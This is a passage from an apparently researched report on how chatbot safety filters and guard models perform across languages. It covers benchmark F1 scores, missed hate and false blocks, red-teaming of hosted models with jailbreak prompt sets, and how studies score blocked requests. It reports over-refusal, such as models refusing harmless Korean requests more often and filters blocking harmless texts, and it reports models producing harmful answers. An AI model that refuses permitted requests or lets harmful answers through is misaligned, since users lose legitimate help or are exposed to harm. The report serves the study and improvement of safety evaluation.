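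When rates are this close to 100%, a small difference between them can also mean a large relative difference in harmful answers. Rates of 98.5% in English and 97% in Hindi would mean twice as many harmful answers in Hindi. An average over all kinds of harm can also hide gaps. Mythos Preview had a high overall rate but failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal drugs and other controlled substances. Languages with similar averages could differ just as much within one category.

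According to the card, Mythos Preview wrongly refused only 0.06% of harmless requests. If that is the model's own rate, without filters, then a filter that blocked even 1% of harmless requests in some language would account for nearly all the harmless requests stopped in that language. As models refuse fewer harmless requests, the filter's false blocks make up a larger share of the errors users see.

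### Whether European law requires figures by language

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires some companies to report the accuracy of their automated moderation by language. Article 15 requires online intermediaries, except small firms, to publish regular reports on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. Article 42 requires very large online platforms to break these indicators down by official language of the member states. These are platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

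An ordinary chatbot fits these definitions poorly. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, whereas a chatbot normally answers one person in private. It defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, which describes screening a prompt better than screening an answer the model wrote. The Commission can also designate very large search engines, and a chatbot that searches the web might count as one, but Article 42 requires the breakdown by language only from platforms.

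A social network with a built-in chatbot has to report accuracy by language for its moderation of users' posts, but it may use a different filter for the chatbot. If so, error rates for Polish posts would be a poor guide to how the chatbot's filter handles Polish questions.

Even a disclosure duty that reached chatbots would cover only the EU's 24 official languages, leaving out Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. Companies would still have to disclose much more than they do now. Azure's list of tested languages includes six of the 24. AWS lists all 24 for Bedrock's Standard tier but tuned the filter for only ten of them.

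## Tests of filters on their own, language by language

Providers publish few error rates by language, so most of the available figures come from outside researchers who run filters on labelled texts. These tests leave out the main model, so they measure the filter's own errors but not how many harmful answers would reach users. Most cover guard models that anyone can download and run.

### Translated English tests

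In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2024) translated three English test sets into eight languages with Google Translate. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, into high-resource (Chinese, German and Russian), medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Indonesian) and low-resource (Bengali and Swahili). They also used four test sets that were already multilingual.

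Four guard models were scored by F1, a measure that combines recall with precision. If a filter catches C harmful texts, misses M and blocks B harmless ones, F1 is 2C ÷ (2C + M + B), which reaches 100% only if the filter makes no errors. F1 counts a missed harmful text the same as a blocked harmless one. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 400 harmless texts. A filter that misses 10% of the harmful texts and blocks 25% of the harmless ones has an F1 of 62%. One that misses 40% and blocks 5% has an F1 of 67%. The scores are close, though the first filter errs mostly by blocking harmless texts and the second by missing harmful ones.

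Yang and colleagues reported results by language group for one guard model, Aegis-Defensive, which is Llama Guard trained further on a safety dataset called Aegis.

| Test set | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85% | 83% | 78% | 67% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69% | 64% | 61% | 52% |
| ToxicChat | 64% | 54% | 45% | 23% |

F1 fell at every step on all three test sets, partly because the model often labelled harmless prompts in low-resource languages as unsafe. On another test set, XSafety, F1 was higher outside English (73%) than in English (68%). Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because XSafety contains only unsafe prompts. A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on such a test.

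English results were also a poor guide to which guard model would do best in other languages. On the Aegis test set in English, MD-Judge had an F1 of 85% and Llama Guard 3 had 69%. On the translations, MD-Judge's F1 fell to 35%, while Llama Guard 3's fell only to 64%.

A filter may also score low partly because its definition of harm differs from the test set's. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 2's list of prohibited categories with one written for RTP-LX, a multilingual test set of toxic prompts, the filter's F1 score rose from 40% to 53% in English and from 36% to 52% in other languages.

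### Guard models with multilingual training

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to improve multilingual filtering with more training data. Their guard model covers 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. They trained it on 1.91 million samples. About 1.47 million were machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots. The translations kept the labels of the English originals, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the real conversations.

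To check the translations, Kumar and colleagues paid bilingual annotators to judge 50 items in each language. The annotators rated translation quality at 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful was nearly always the same for the English original and its translation, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed much less with one another about which texts were harmful, scoring only 0.46. The English labels therefore still applied after translation, but people often disagreed about those labels.

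On a test set of 29,000 translated samples, PolyGuard had an F1 of 87% for detecting harmful requests, compared with 68% for Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard had an advantage here because its training data came from the same English dataset as the test. On test sets from other sources, it averaged 75%, compared with 71% for Aegis-Defensive and 61% for Llama Guard 3.

Kumar and colleagues reported one F1 score for English and one for all the other languages combined, which could hide a weak result in a single language. They also measured recall on several collections of toxic text, some of which are in one language. PolyGuard caught 85% of the toxic texts in an English collection, 65% in a Ukrainian one and 46% in a collection of Thai tweets, although its training data included Thai and not Ukrainian. Llama Guard 3, which Meta lists as supporting Thai, caught 12% of the toxic Thai tweets and 40% of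 the toxic English texts. The collections differ in their sources and in what they count as toxic, so language explains only part of these differences.

In another experiment, a version of PolyGuard trained only on translations had an F1 of 85% on the translated test set, while a version trained only on real conversations had 65%. On the collections of toxic text, the version trained on real conversations did slightly better, with average recall of 82% against 80%. A translated test set can therefore favour a filter trained on translations over one that does as well or better on other text.

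PolyGuard covers no low-resource languages, because Kumar and colleagues lacked good enough multilingual models to translate and label text in them. Alibaba lists far more languages for its guard model, Qwen3Guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Alibaba's average scores use whichever mode did better on each test set, but a company running the filter has to choose a mode without knowing which will suit its users' messages. For RTP-LX, Alibaba averaged the results for 30 languages into one score, which could hide a very poor result in any of them.

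### Hateful texts and harmless look-alikes

Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 11 languages and reported each language separately. They used HateCheck, an English test suite, and its multilingual successor, in which native-speaking experts wrote or checked the texts. The texts follow the same plan in every language but aren't translations of one another.

The harmful texts, about 140 per language, express hatred of a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones, about 900 per language, resemble hate speech on the surface, such as the English sentence "We fought hard for queer rights." They include posts that quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it, sentences that negate a hateful claim, and neutral mentions of a group. A filter that relies on particular words will tend to pass the harmful texts and block the harmless ones.

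The five systems tested were a word list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard. The table gives results for the two larger guard models in four of the languages. For Qwen3Guard, only the label "unsafe" counts as a block.

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless blocked | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: AUC | PolyGuard: harmless blocked | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: AUC |
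|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

In romanised Hindi, Qwen3Guard blocked 20% of the harmless texts and 23% of the hateful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. PolyGuard blocked 57% of the harmless texts and 60% of the hateful ones. As with the word list, Hindi looks like the best-served language if only false blocks are counted.

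In Arabic, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both had an AUC of 0.59, so neither was better than the other at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. PolyGuard missed 16% of the hateful texts, compared with 63% for Qwen3Guard, because it blocked more of everything, including 69% of the harmless texts. As in the invented Amharic example, changing the threshold would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

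Native speakers classified the same texts much more accurately than the filters did. Sabadin and colleagues measured the speakers' performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless texts that a person labels correctly. For yes-or-no decisions, this equals the AUC. Individual annotators averaged 0.99 in English, 0.91 in German, 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi. The English figure overstates their accuracy because that suite kept only texts on which most annotators agreed. Even so, the five systems scored reliably lower than the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators disputed many of the labels.

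The false-block rates would be lower on ordinary messages, because few of them look like hate speech. The rates also depend on the filter's settings. In strict mode, which also blocks texts rated "controversial", the small Qwen3Guard stopped between 78% and 85% of the harmless texts in ten languages. A company that chose this mode to catch more hate speech would also block most messages that argue against it.

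The test has other limits. Developers designed the three guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but these texts are statements like those people post on social media. The models might do better on requests for help with a crime. Sabadin and colleagues tested no commercial service, and none of their 11 languages is low-resource the way Amharic is. The texts also aren't translations of one another, so those in one language may be harder to judge than those in another.

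The authors also have a financial interest in the subject. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. The authors argue that filters should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, an approach Tuteliq pursues. They declare this interest and tested none of the company's products. They have also released their code and each system's output for every text, so other researchers can check the figures.

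### Why the larger models helped only some languages

The small Qwen3Guard was mediocre in every language, with AUCs from 0.54 in romanised Hindi to 0.73 in English. The larger models, Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard, were much better in nine of the languages, where both raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

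Replacing the small Qwen3Guard with the large one would cut misses from 42% to 19% in Polish but raise them from 50% to 63% in Arabic. In Arabic, the larger model blocked fewer harmful and harmless texts alike, and it was little better at telling them apart. It was also more reluctant to block in Polish, but there it distinguished the two so much better that it still missed fewer harmful texts.

Sabadin and colleagues didn't test what caused this pattern, but their results rule out some simple explanations. The texts were intelligible, since native speakers judged them well, and PolyGuard's 17 training languages included both Arabic and Hindi.

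For Hindi, the script is a likely cause. PolyGuard's translated Hindi examples were presumably in Devanagari, so it would have learned little from them about Hindi in Latin letters. Making a model larger doesn't help much if its training examples are in the wrong script. The toxicity classifier reached an AUC of 0.64 in romanised Hindi, higher than any guard model, so a filter doesn't need to be large to do somewhat better.

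The Arabic results are harder to explain. PolyGuard's Arabic training examples were mostly translated from English, but so were its Polish and Dutch ones, and its AUC was 0.79 in Polish and 0.85 in Dutch. Perhaps more of what a model learns from English carries over to European languages than to Arabic. Another possibility is that Alibaba's Qwen models, from which all three guard models descend, handle Arabic poorly. Kumar and colleagues also built a version of PolyGuard on a model from the French company Mistral. Running that version on the same Arabic texts would help to show whether Qwen is the cause.

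Some of the gain in English may also come from memorisation rather than better detection. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on its texts, and larger models tend to memorise more of their training data.

### Gaps that arise by chance

A test can show a gap between languages even if the filter treats them all alike, because measured rates vary by chance. Suppose a filter blocks 10% of harmless texts in each of ten languages, and a tester tries 100 harmless texts in each. By chance, the filter might block 6 in one language and 15 in another. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this many times and found an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates.

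A short calculation gives the same answer. With 100 texts and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 points. The highest and lowest of ten values drawn from the same bell curve are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, which is 9.2 points here. As in the simulations, the gap due to chance grows with the number of languages and shrinks slowly as the tester adds texts.

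| Languages compared | 100 texts each | 200 texts each | 400 texts each | 800 texts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 6.9 points | 4.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 6.5 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 11.1 points | 7.9 points | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, resamples the test items many times and records how much the result varies. It works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest rates across languages. In simulations with ten languages, intervals that should have contained the true gap 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time when that gap was 10 points. They never contained a true gap of zero, because the gap can't be negative.

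Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The tester repeatedly shuffles the results among the languages, as if language made no difference, and measures the gap each time. Several thousand shuffles show how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Many HateCheck texts come from the same sentence template, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss others from that template. The researchers therefore shuffled whole templates. Each language had only about 20 templates for hateful texts, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent texts.

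The gaps in missed hate were still far larger than chance would explain. The gap was 68.6 points for Qwen3Guard-8B, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and 39.3 points for PolyGuard, compared with 12.7. Without romanised Hindi, the gaps were 54.9 points against 20.1 for Qwen3Guard-8B, and 15.1 against 8.4 for PolyGuard.

The gaps between languages in false blocks were no larger than chance would produce, at 11.2 points for Qwen3Guard-8B (11.6 expected by chance) and 12.3 for PolyGuard (12.6 expected). This weakens the paper's claim that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers both by missing harmful texts and by blocking more harmless texts than in any other language. The high miss rate in Arabic is well supported, but the extra false blocks could be due to chance.

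Detecting real gaps between languages takes many texts. If the usual error rate is 10%, a tester needs about 200 texts per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language whose rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 if the rate is 5 points higher. These numbers apply separately to each kind of error and each category of harm. A test of ten languages, both kinds of error and four categories would take 16,000 texts to detect 10-point differences and 64,000 to detect 5-point ones, and more if many of the texts shared a template.

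### Commercial services

Kumar and colleagues compared PolyGuard, in several languages, with three commercial services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's text-moderation service and Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Each table cell gives F1 in English, then the average F1 for other languages. MultiJail is a multilingual set of prompts meant to elicit unsafe answers.

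| Filter | RTP-LX | OpenAI Moderation | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 91%, 83% | 74%, 70% | 94%, 86% |
| OpenAI | 88%, 74% | 74%, 68% | 83%, 67% |
| Google | 90%, 83% | 60%, 54% | 83%, 81% |
| Perspective API | 97%, 82% | 69%, 64% | 54%, 45% |

Every filter did worse outside English on all three test sets. OpenAI's service lost 16 points on MultiJail and Google's lost 2, so commercial filters can differ widely in how consistently they perform across languages. Scores fell further on XSafety, from 58% to 22% for OpenAI's service and from 72% to 35% for PolyGuard. Almost every filter lost about half its score or more on XSafety, which may be partly due to the test set. GPT-4o labelled both XSafety and MultiJail, so any mistakes it made in a particular language would lower the filters' scores in that language.

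In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) studied commercial services in more detail, but only in English. They sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. Google's service was the Natural Language API, and Microsoft's was Azure Content Moderator, not the filter built into Azure OpenAI. They finished before OpenAI released its multilingual moderation model in September 2024. The table shows results on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of texts in which much of the hate is implicit.

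| Service | Harmless blocked | Hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 0.87 |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 0.79 |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 0.67 |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 0.65 |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |

Perspective API missed three-quarters of the hateful texts but had the second-best AUC, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them without blocking nearly as many harmless ones. Google's service had the lowest AUC, and changing its threshold would have helped less.

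Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words that name a group. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made harmless texts more likely to be blocked, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful texts more likely to pass. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service labelled 385 as toxic. The commercial filters therefore made the same kind of mistake as Sabadin and colleagues' open filters, even in English, the language with the most training data. Equal treatment across languages would have limited benefit, since a filter that handled Korean exactly as these services handled English could still miss half the implicit hate.

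Assoudi (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, tested content filters on about 630 online comments in Darija, the Arabic that Moroccans speak every day. Roughly half of the comments were toxic. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services each caught about 47% of the toxic comments and blocked about 16% of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a general language model instructed to act as a moderator, caught 94% of the toxic comments, but its published scores imply that it also blocked about 65% of the clean ones. A small classifier from Typica.ai caught 81% of the toxic comments and blocked about 15% of the clean ones.

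Assoudi founded Typica.ai, and the test conditions favoured the company's classifier. The company assembled the classifier's training data and added its own annotations to the test set, so both probably reflect the same idea of what counts as toxic. Assoudi also removed comments written mostly in Latin letters, though Moroccans often mix Darija with French. The classifier, which was built for Arabic script, was therefore not tested on the kind of text that the guard models failed on in Hindi. The test comments and every system's predictions are public, so other researchers can relabel the comments and recalculate the scores.

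The comparison has no matching English test, so it doesn't show how much worse the general services are in Darija than in English. OpenAI's service missed about 53% of the toxic Darija comments, but an earlier version missed the same share of hateful texts in one of Hartmann and colleagues' English sets, which focuses on implicit hate and stereotypes. Implicit insults are hard to detect in any language. Separating that difficulty from the effect of Darija would require English comments with the same mix of open and implicit insults as the Darija ones.

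### What translated test sets measure

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 test sets, 27 about safety and 10 about general language ability. Native speakers wrote all the material in only eight. Two were translated entirely from English, two were entirely synthetic, and 25 combined several methods.

According to Mustafa and Wu, a test set translated from English mainly measures how far safety behaviour learned in well-resourced languages transfers to others. This is useful because a filter that blocks an English request for bomb-making instructions but passes a faithful Bengali translation has failed on a harm its developers clearly meant to cover. But a translated set contains only harms that someone first thought of in English, so it leaves out local slang and culture-specific insults.

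Test items written by native speakers are closer to what people really type than translated items are, but they are harder to match in difficulty across languages. A tester could use both. If a filter did well on translated Bengali but badly on native Bengali, its developers would know that it could process the language but had learned too little about how Bengali speakers express harm.

Mustafa and Wu also scored each test set from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, such as native data, local categories of harm and attention to false blocks. These scores are rough, because when the second author independently rescored 12 of the test sets, the two agreed exactly on only 51% of the scores, though 92% were within one point. The review's counts of the languages covered depend less on judgement. Low-resource languages were the main focus of nine of the ten general-ability sets but only seven of the 27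 safety sets. Mustafa and Wu found that safety tests still largely omit Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa.

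## Tests of whole hosted systems across languages

Researchers measure how many harmful answers reach users by sending requests to a hosted model and grading what comes back. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of this kind in 2023 found ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In tests from 2026, some models were still less safe outside English, but others were least safe in English, and some that looked safe in a low-resource language had failed to understand it.

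### Services that are least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 16 models from five companies. Most were the companies' smaller or faster models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are, which gave 61 configurations. They sent each configuration the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

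| Company's models | Unsafe answers, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language. English did much worse than Bengali in Grok's eight configurations without step-by-step reasoning, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect from the 2023 results.

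If language made no difference, English would have the worst result for about one model in ten. It had the worst result for six of the 16 models, but four of those six were versions of Grok. The reversal is therefore well established for Grok on these prompts, but much less so for hosted models in general.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 53 of the configurations on part of XSafety, sending each prompt once. English was again the least safe language for 22 of them, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in that group. Whether a service is least safe in English can therefore depend on the test set.

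The researchers don't know why some models do worse in English. Prompts first written in English may work better in their original wording. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, which used machine translation, while MultiJail used human translators. But both sets rely on translation, so the XSafety result does little to rule out this explanation.

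### Separating the system, the prompt and the language

A service may give more unsafe answers in Swahili because it is weak in Swahili, because Swahili is hard for every service, or because some prompts changed meaning in translation. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method examiners use to estimate both pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. They treated each service as a pupil and each safe answer as a correct one.

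In this model, the chance of a safe answer is σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ converts any number into a probability. θ is the service's general robustness, and δ is its strength or weakness in a given language. β is the prompt's hardness in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The multiplier α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer services from less safe ones.

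In an invented example with α set to 1, a service whose robustness exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 2 gives a safe answer 88% of the time in English. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the figure falls to 82%. If Swahili adds a further 1.5 to the difficulty of this particular prompt, it falls to 50%.

The model can separate these terms because every service received every prompt in every language. If nearly all services do worse on nearly all prompts in Swahili, the model assigns the drop to the language. If they do worse on only one prompt, it assigns the drop to that prompt's Swahili version, and if only one service does worse across many prompts, it assigns the drop to that service. To put the languages on a common scale, the researchers used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, much as examiners repeat some questions in two versions of an exam.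 These prompts weren't perfectly alike, but English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations when the researchers used each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English.

Prompt-specific difficulties affected 44% of prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17% to 27% in each of the other languages. Bad translations caused a few of these difficulties. The Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car asked about warming one, so a service that answered it could be marked down for a harmless reply. Native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they checked. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

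This method doesn't separate the filter's effect from the main model's, because θ and δ describe the whole service. If a filter blocks more harmful requests in Bengali than in English, the service's δ for Bengali goes up, just as it would if the main model refused more of them.

### Korean against English

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Korean in more depth. The team, from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. Professional translators put the prompts into Korean. For 670 of the tasks, the study also replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones, to separate the effect of language from that of setting. A panel of three language models scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, giving more weight to more dangerous content.

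On tasks with no national setting, 12 of the 14 models produced less harm in Korean than in English. Switching the language to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching the setting to a Korean one lowered it by about 4.

The original prompts may explain much of this. Their writers had refined them in English against American models until they worked, and translation probably undid some of that work. Lee and colleagues therefore rewrote all the tasks as plain one- or two-sentence requests and counted how often the models complied. On average, compliance was only about 0.9 percentage points lower in Korean than in English, because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Models from companies that keep their weights private, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while the five general-purpose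 models with openly available weights complied more often, by 6 points.

DeepSeek V3.2 was one of those five, but Zhang and colleagues found DeepSeek's chat model least safe in English. The two teams used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model, so both results could be correct. A company choosing a model for Korean users could still draw opposite conclusions from the two studies.

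Lee and colleagues also gave the models a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt. The models refused these more often in Korean too, in some cases about twice as often as in English. Part of the apparent safety in Korean therefore comes from a general tendency to refuse, which also affects Korean speakers with ordinary questions. But 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers in Korean when the researchers left out the refusals, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole difference.

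These results say little about low-resource languages, since Korean has plenty of digital text.

### Models that are safe because they don't understand

Anyanwu and colleagues tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. More than half the prompts were new and dealt with Nigerian situations, such as false claims about elections and stereotypes about ethnic groups. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the prompt.

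Refusal rates reached 69% in English but fell as low as 0% in Yoruba. Many of the Yoruba answers were harmless, though, because they were incoherent or off topic. Aya 101, which the company Cohere trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts, and it gave harmful answers to 60% of the English ones. GPT-4o mini showed the older pattern most clearly, as its rate of harmful answers was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English.

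A model can look safer than it is because it doesn't understand the prompts. Suppose a model understands every English prompt and gives harmful answers to 30% of them. In Yoruba it understands only 28% and gives harmful answers to half of those, so its overall rate is 14%. It looks about twice as safe in Yoruba, although it is much more likely to give a harmful answer to a prompt it understands. If its developers improve its Yoruba without improving its safety training, its overall rate could rise towards 50%. A filter that already missed harmful Yoruba requests would then let far more harmful answers through.

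Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok gave safer answers outside English because it misunderstood more prompts. Grok failed to understand about 4% of prompts in Javanese and 0.6% in English. Leaving those answers out changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, so misunderstanding does not explain why Grok did worse in English. It seems to matter much more for the older and smaller models in the Nigerian study, though that study also tested different languages.

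Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied the main model's internal representations instead of its answers. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a "refusal direction", a pattern that earlier work has linked to a model's decision to refuse. They repeated this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English direction reappeared.

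They published figures for 12 pairs of model and language, covering versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With literal translations, less than 9% of the English signal carried over in 11 of the pairs, and the figure was slightly negative in six of those. In the remaining pair, Swahili in Llama, 27% carried over. The models distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well in English, so they failed to connect the African languages to that distinction.

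This is a plausible reason for small models to comply more in these languages, but Oppong and colleagues chose to measure internal states instead of answers, and a model might also refuse in Hausa through a different internal pattern. Their experiment involved no filter, but it is relevant to filters because developers often build guard models, such as PolyGuard, from general models of similar size. If the English harm signal doesn't carry over to Hausa in a main model, it may fail in a guard model for the same reason.

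### Why the final answer doesn't isolate the filter

The leak rate depends on both the model's compliance and the filter's recall, so someone who sees only the final answers can't calculate either one. Suppose 2% of harmful requests succeed in both Korean and Swahili. In Korean, the model might comply with 4% of them and the filter might block half of those exchanges. In Swahili, the model might comply with 20% and the filter might block 90%. The service would look equally safe in both languages, but it would depend much more on the filter in Swahili. If the filter failed, harmful answers would be five times as common in Swahili as in Korean.

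Lee and colleagues attribute the closed models' extra caution on plain requests in the Korean results to the companies' safety training. A filter that blocked more requests in Korean than in English, or a combination of training and filtering, could also have produced these figures.

A model's high score may reflect a provider's filter as well as the model's own training, and filtering can differ between models in the same test. Anyanwu and colleagues ran Aya 101 and the smaller of their two Llama models on their own hardware, where no provider's filter could act, but reached the larger Llama model and Qwen3 through the hosting companies Together.ai and Groq. In Zhang and colleagues' test, most of the Gemini models were version 2.5 or later, for which Google leaves the adjustable filters in its developer interface off by default.

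### How studies count a block

When a filter blocks a request, researchers have to decide how to score the result. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared models' behaviour with their own stated rules. It tested four models through Azure and counted each block by Azure's filter as a refusal by the model. If a model's stated rule was to refuse a kind of request, and the filter blocked such a request before it reached the model, the study still counted the model as following its rule. The study also labelled these cases as provider blocks, so they can be separated from the model's own refusals.

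Zhang and colleagues treated invalid and missing answers as missing data and left them out. This is reasonable if the gaps are random, as they might be after a network fault, but a filter blocks the exchanges it scores as most harmful, so the gaps it creates aren't random.

An invented example shows how this choice can reverse a comparison. A tester sends 1,000 harmful requests in each of two languages.

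| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the filter | 50 | 400 |
| Refused by the model | 870 | 530 |
| Harmful answers | 80 | 70 |
| Unsafe rate if blocks count as refusals | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Unsafe rate if blocks are left out | 8.4% | 11.7% |

Bengali is the safer language if blocks count as refusals, but clearly the less safe one if blocked requests are left out. Counting blocks as refusals gives the rate at which users receive harmful answers, while leaving them out gives the rate only for requests that got past the filter. Those requests may be harder to recognise as harmful than the ones it stopped. Neither figure measures how often the main model would have complied without the filter.

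Whether testers count or discard blocked requests can matter even more when the requests are harmless. If a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 harmless Bengali requests and the model refuses another 20, 12% of the requests go unanswered. A tester who discards the blocked requests will report a refusal rate of 2.2% (20 of 900).

What a provider returns for a blocked request can determine how a tester scores it. Google's cloud platform returns an empty answer, which would count as missing under Zhang and colleagues' grading rules. Bedrock returns a prewritten message, which a grader would probably read as a refusal. Blocking the same request would therefore improve Bedrock's results but be left out of Google's.

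Zhang and colleagues audited blocks in this way only for Grok, where the blocks had a tiny effect on unsafe rates. Out of 50,400 attempts per language, xAI's interface blocked 410 in Bengali, 304 in English, 245 in Javanese and 114 in Swahili. Counting these as refusals would lower the English unsafe rate from 22.0% to 21.9% and the Bengali rate from 12.3% to 12.2%. Changing the grader had a larger effect. One Grok configuration's unsafe rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the grader.

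The block counts also offer a rare view of a provider's own screening. If a filter caused the blocks, it stopped less than 1% of these prompts in every language, so nearly all the refusals came from the main model. The filter also blocked over three times as many attempts in Bengali as in Swahili, but this is weak evidence of uneven filtering. The researchers sent each prompt 160 times per language across all the Grok configurations, so two or three prompts that the filter recognised in Bengali could account for the difference.

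Blocks may have had a larger effect on the XSafety results. Zhang and colleagues dropped eight Gemini configurations from those results because of API errors. If some of those errors were blocks, then filtering was part of the reason for the exclusions.

### What changes when the filter moves

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating a filter's effect, because the researchers could see what the model wrote without one. They work at Microsoft, which makes the filter they tested, and at Goodfire, an AI company. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, all in English, covering Azure's four harm categories at every level of severity. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with external filtering off.

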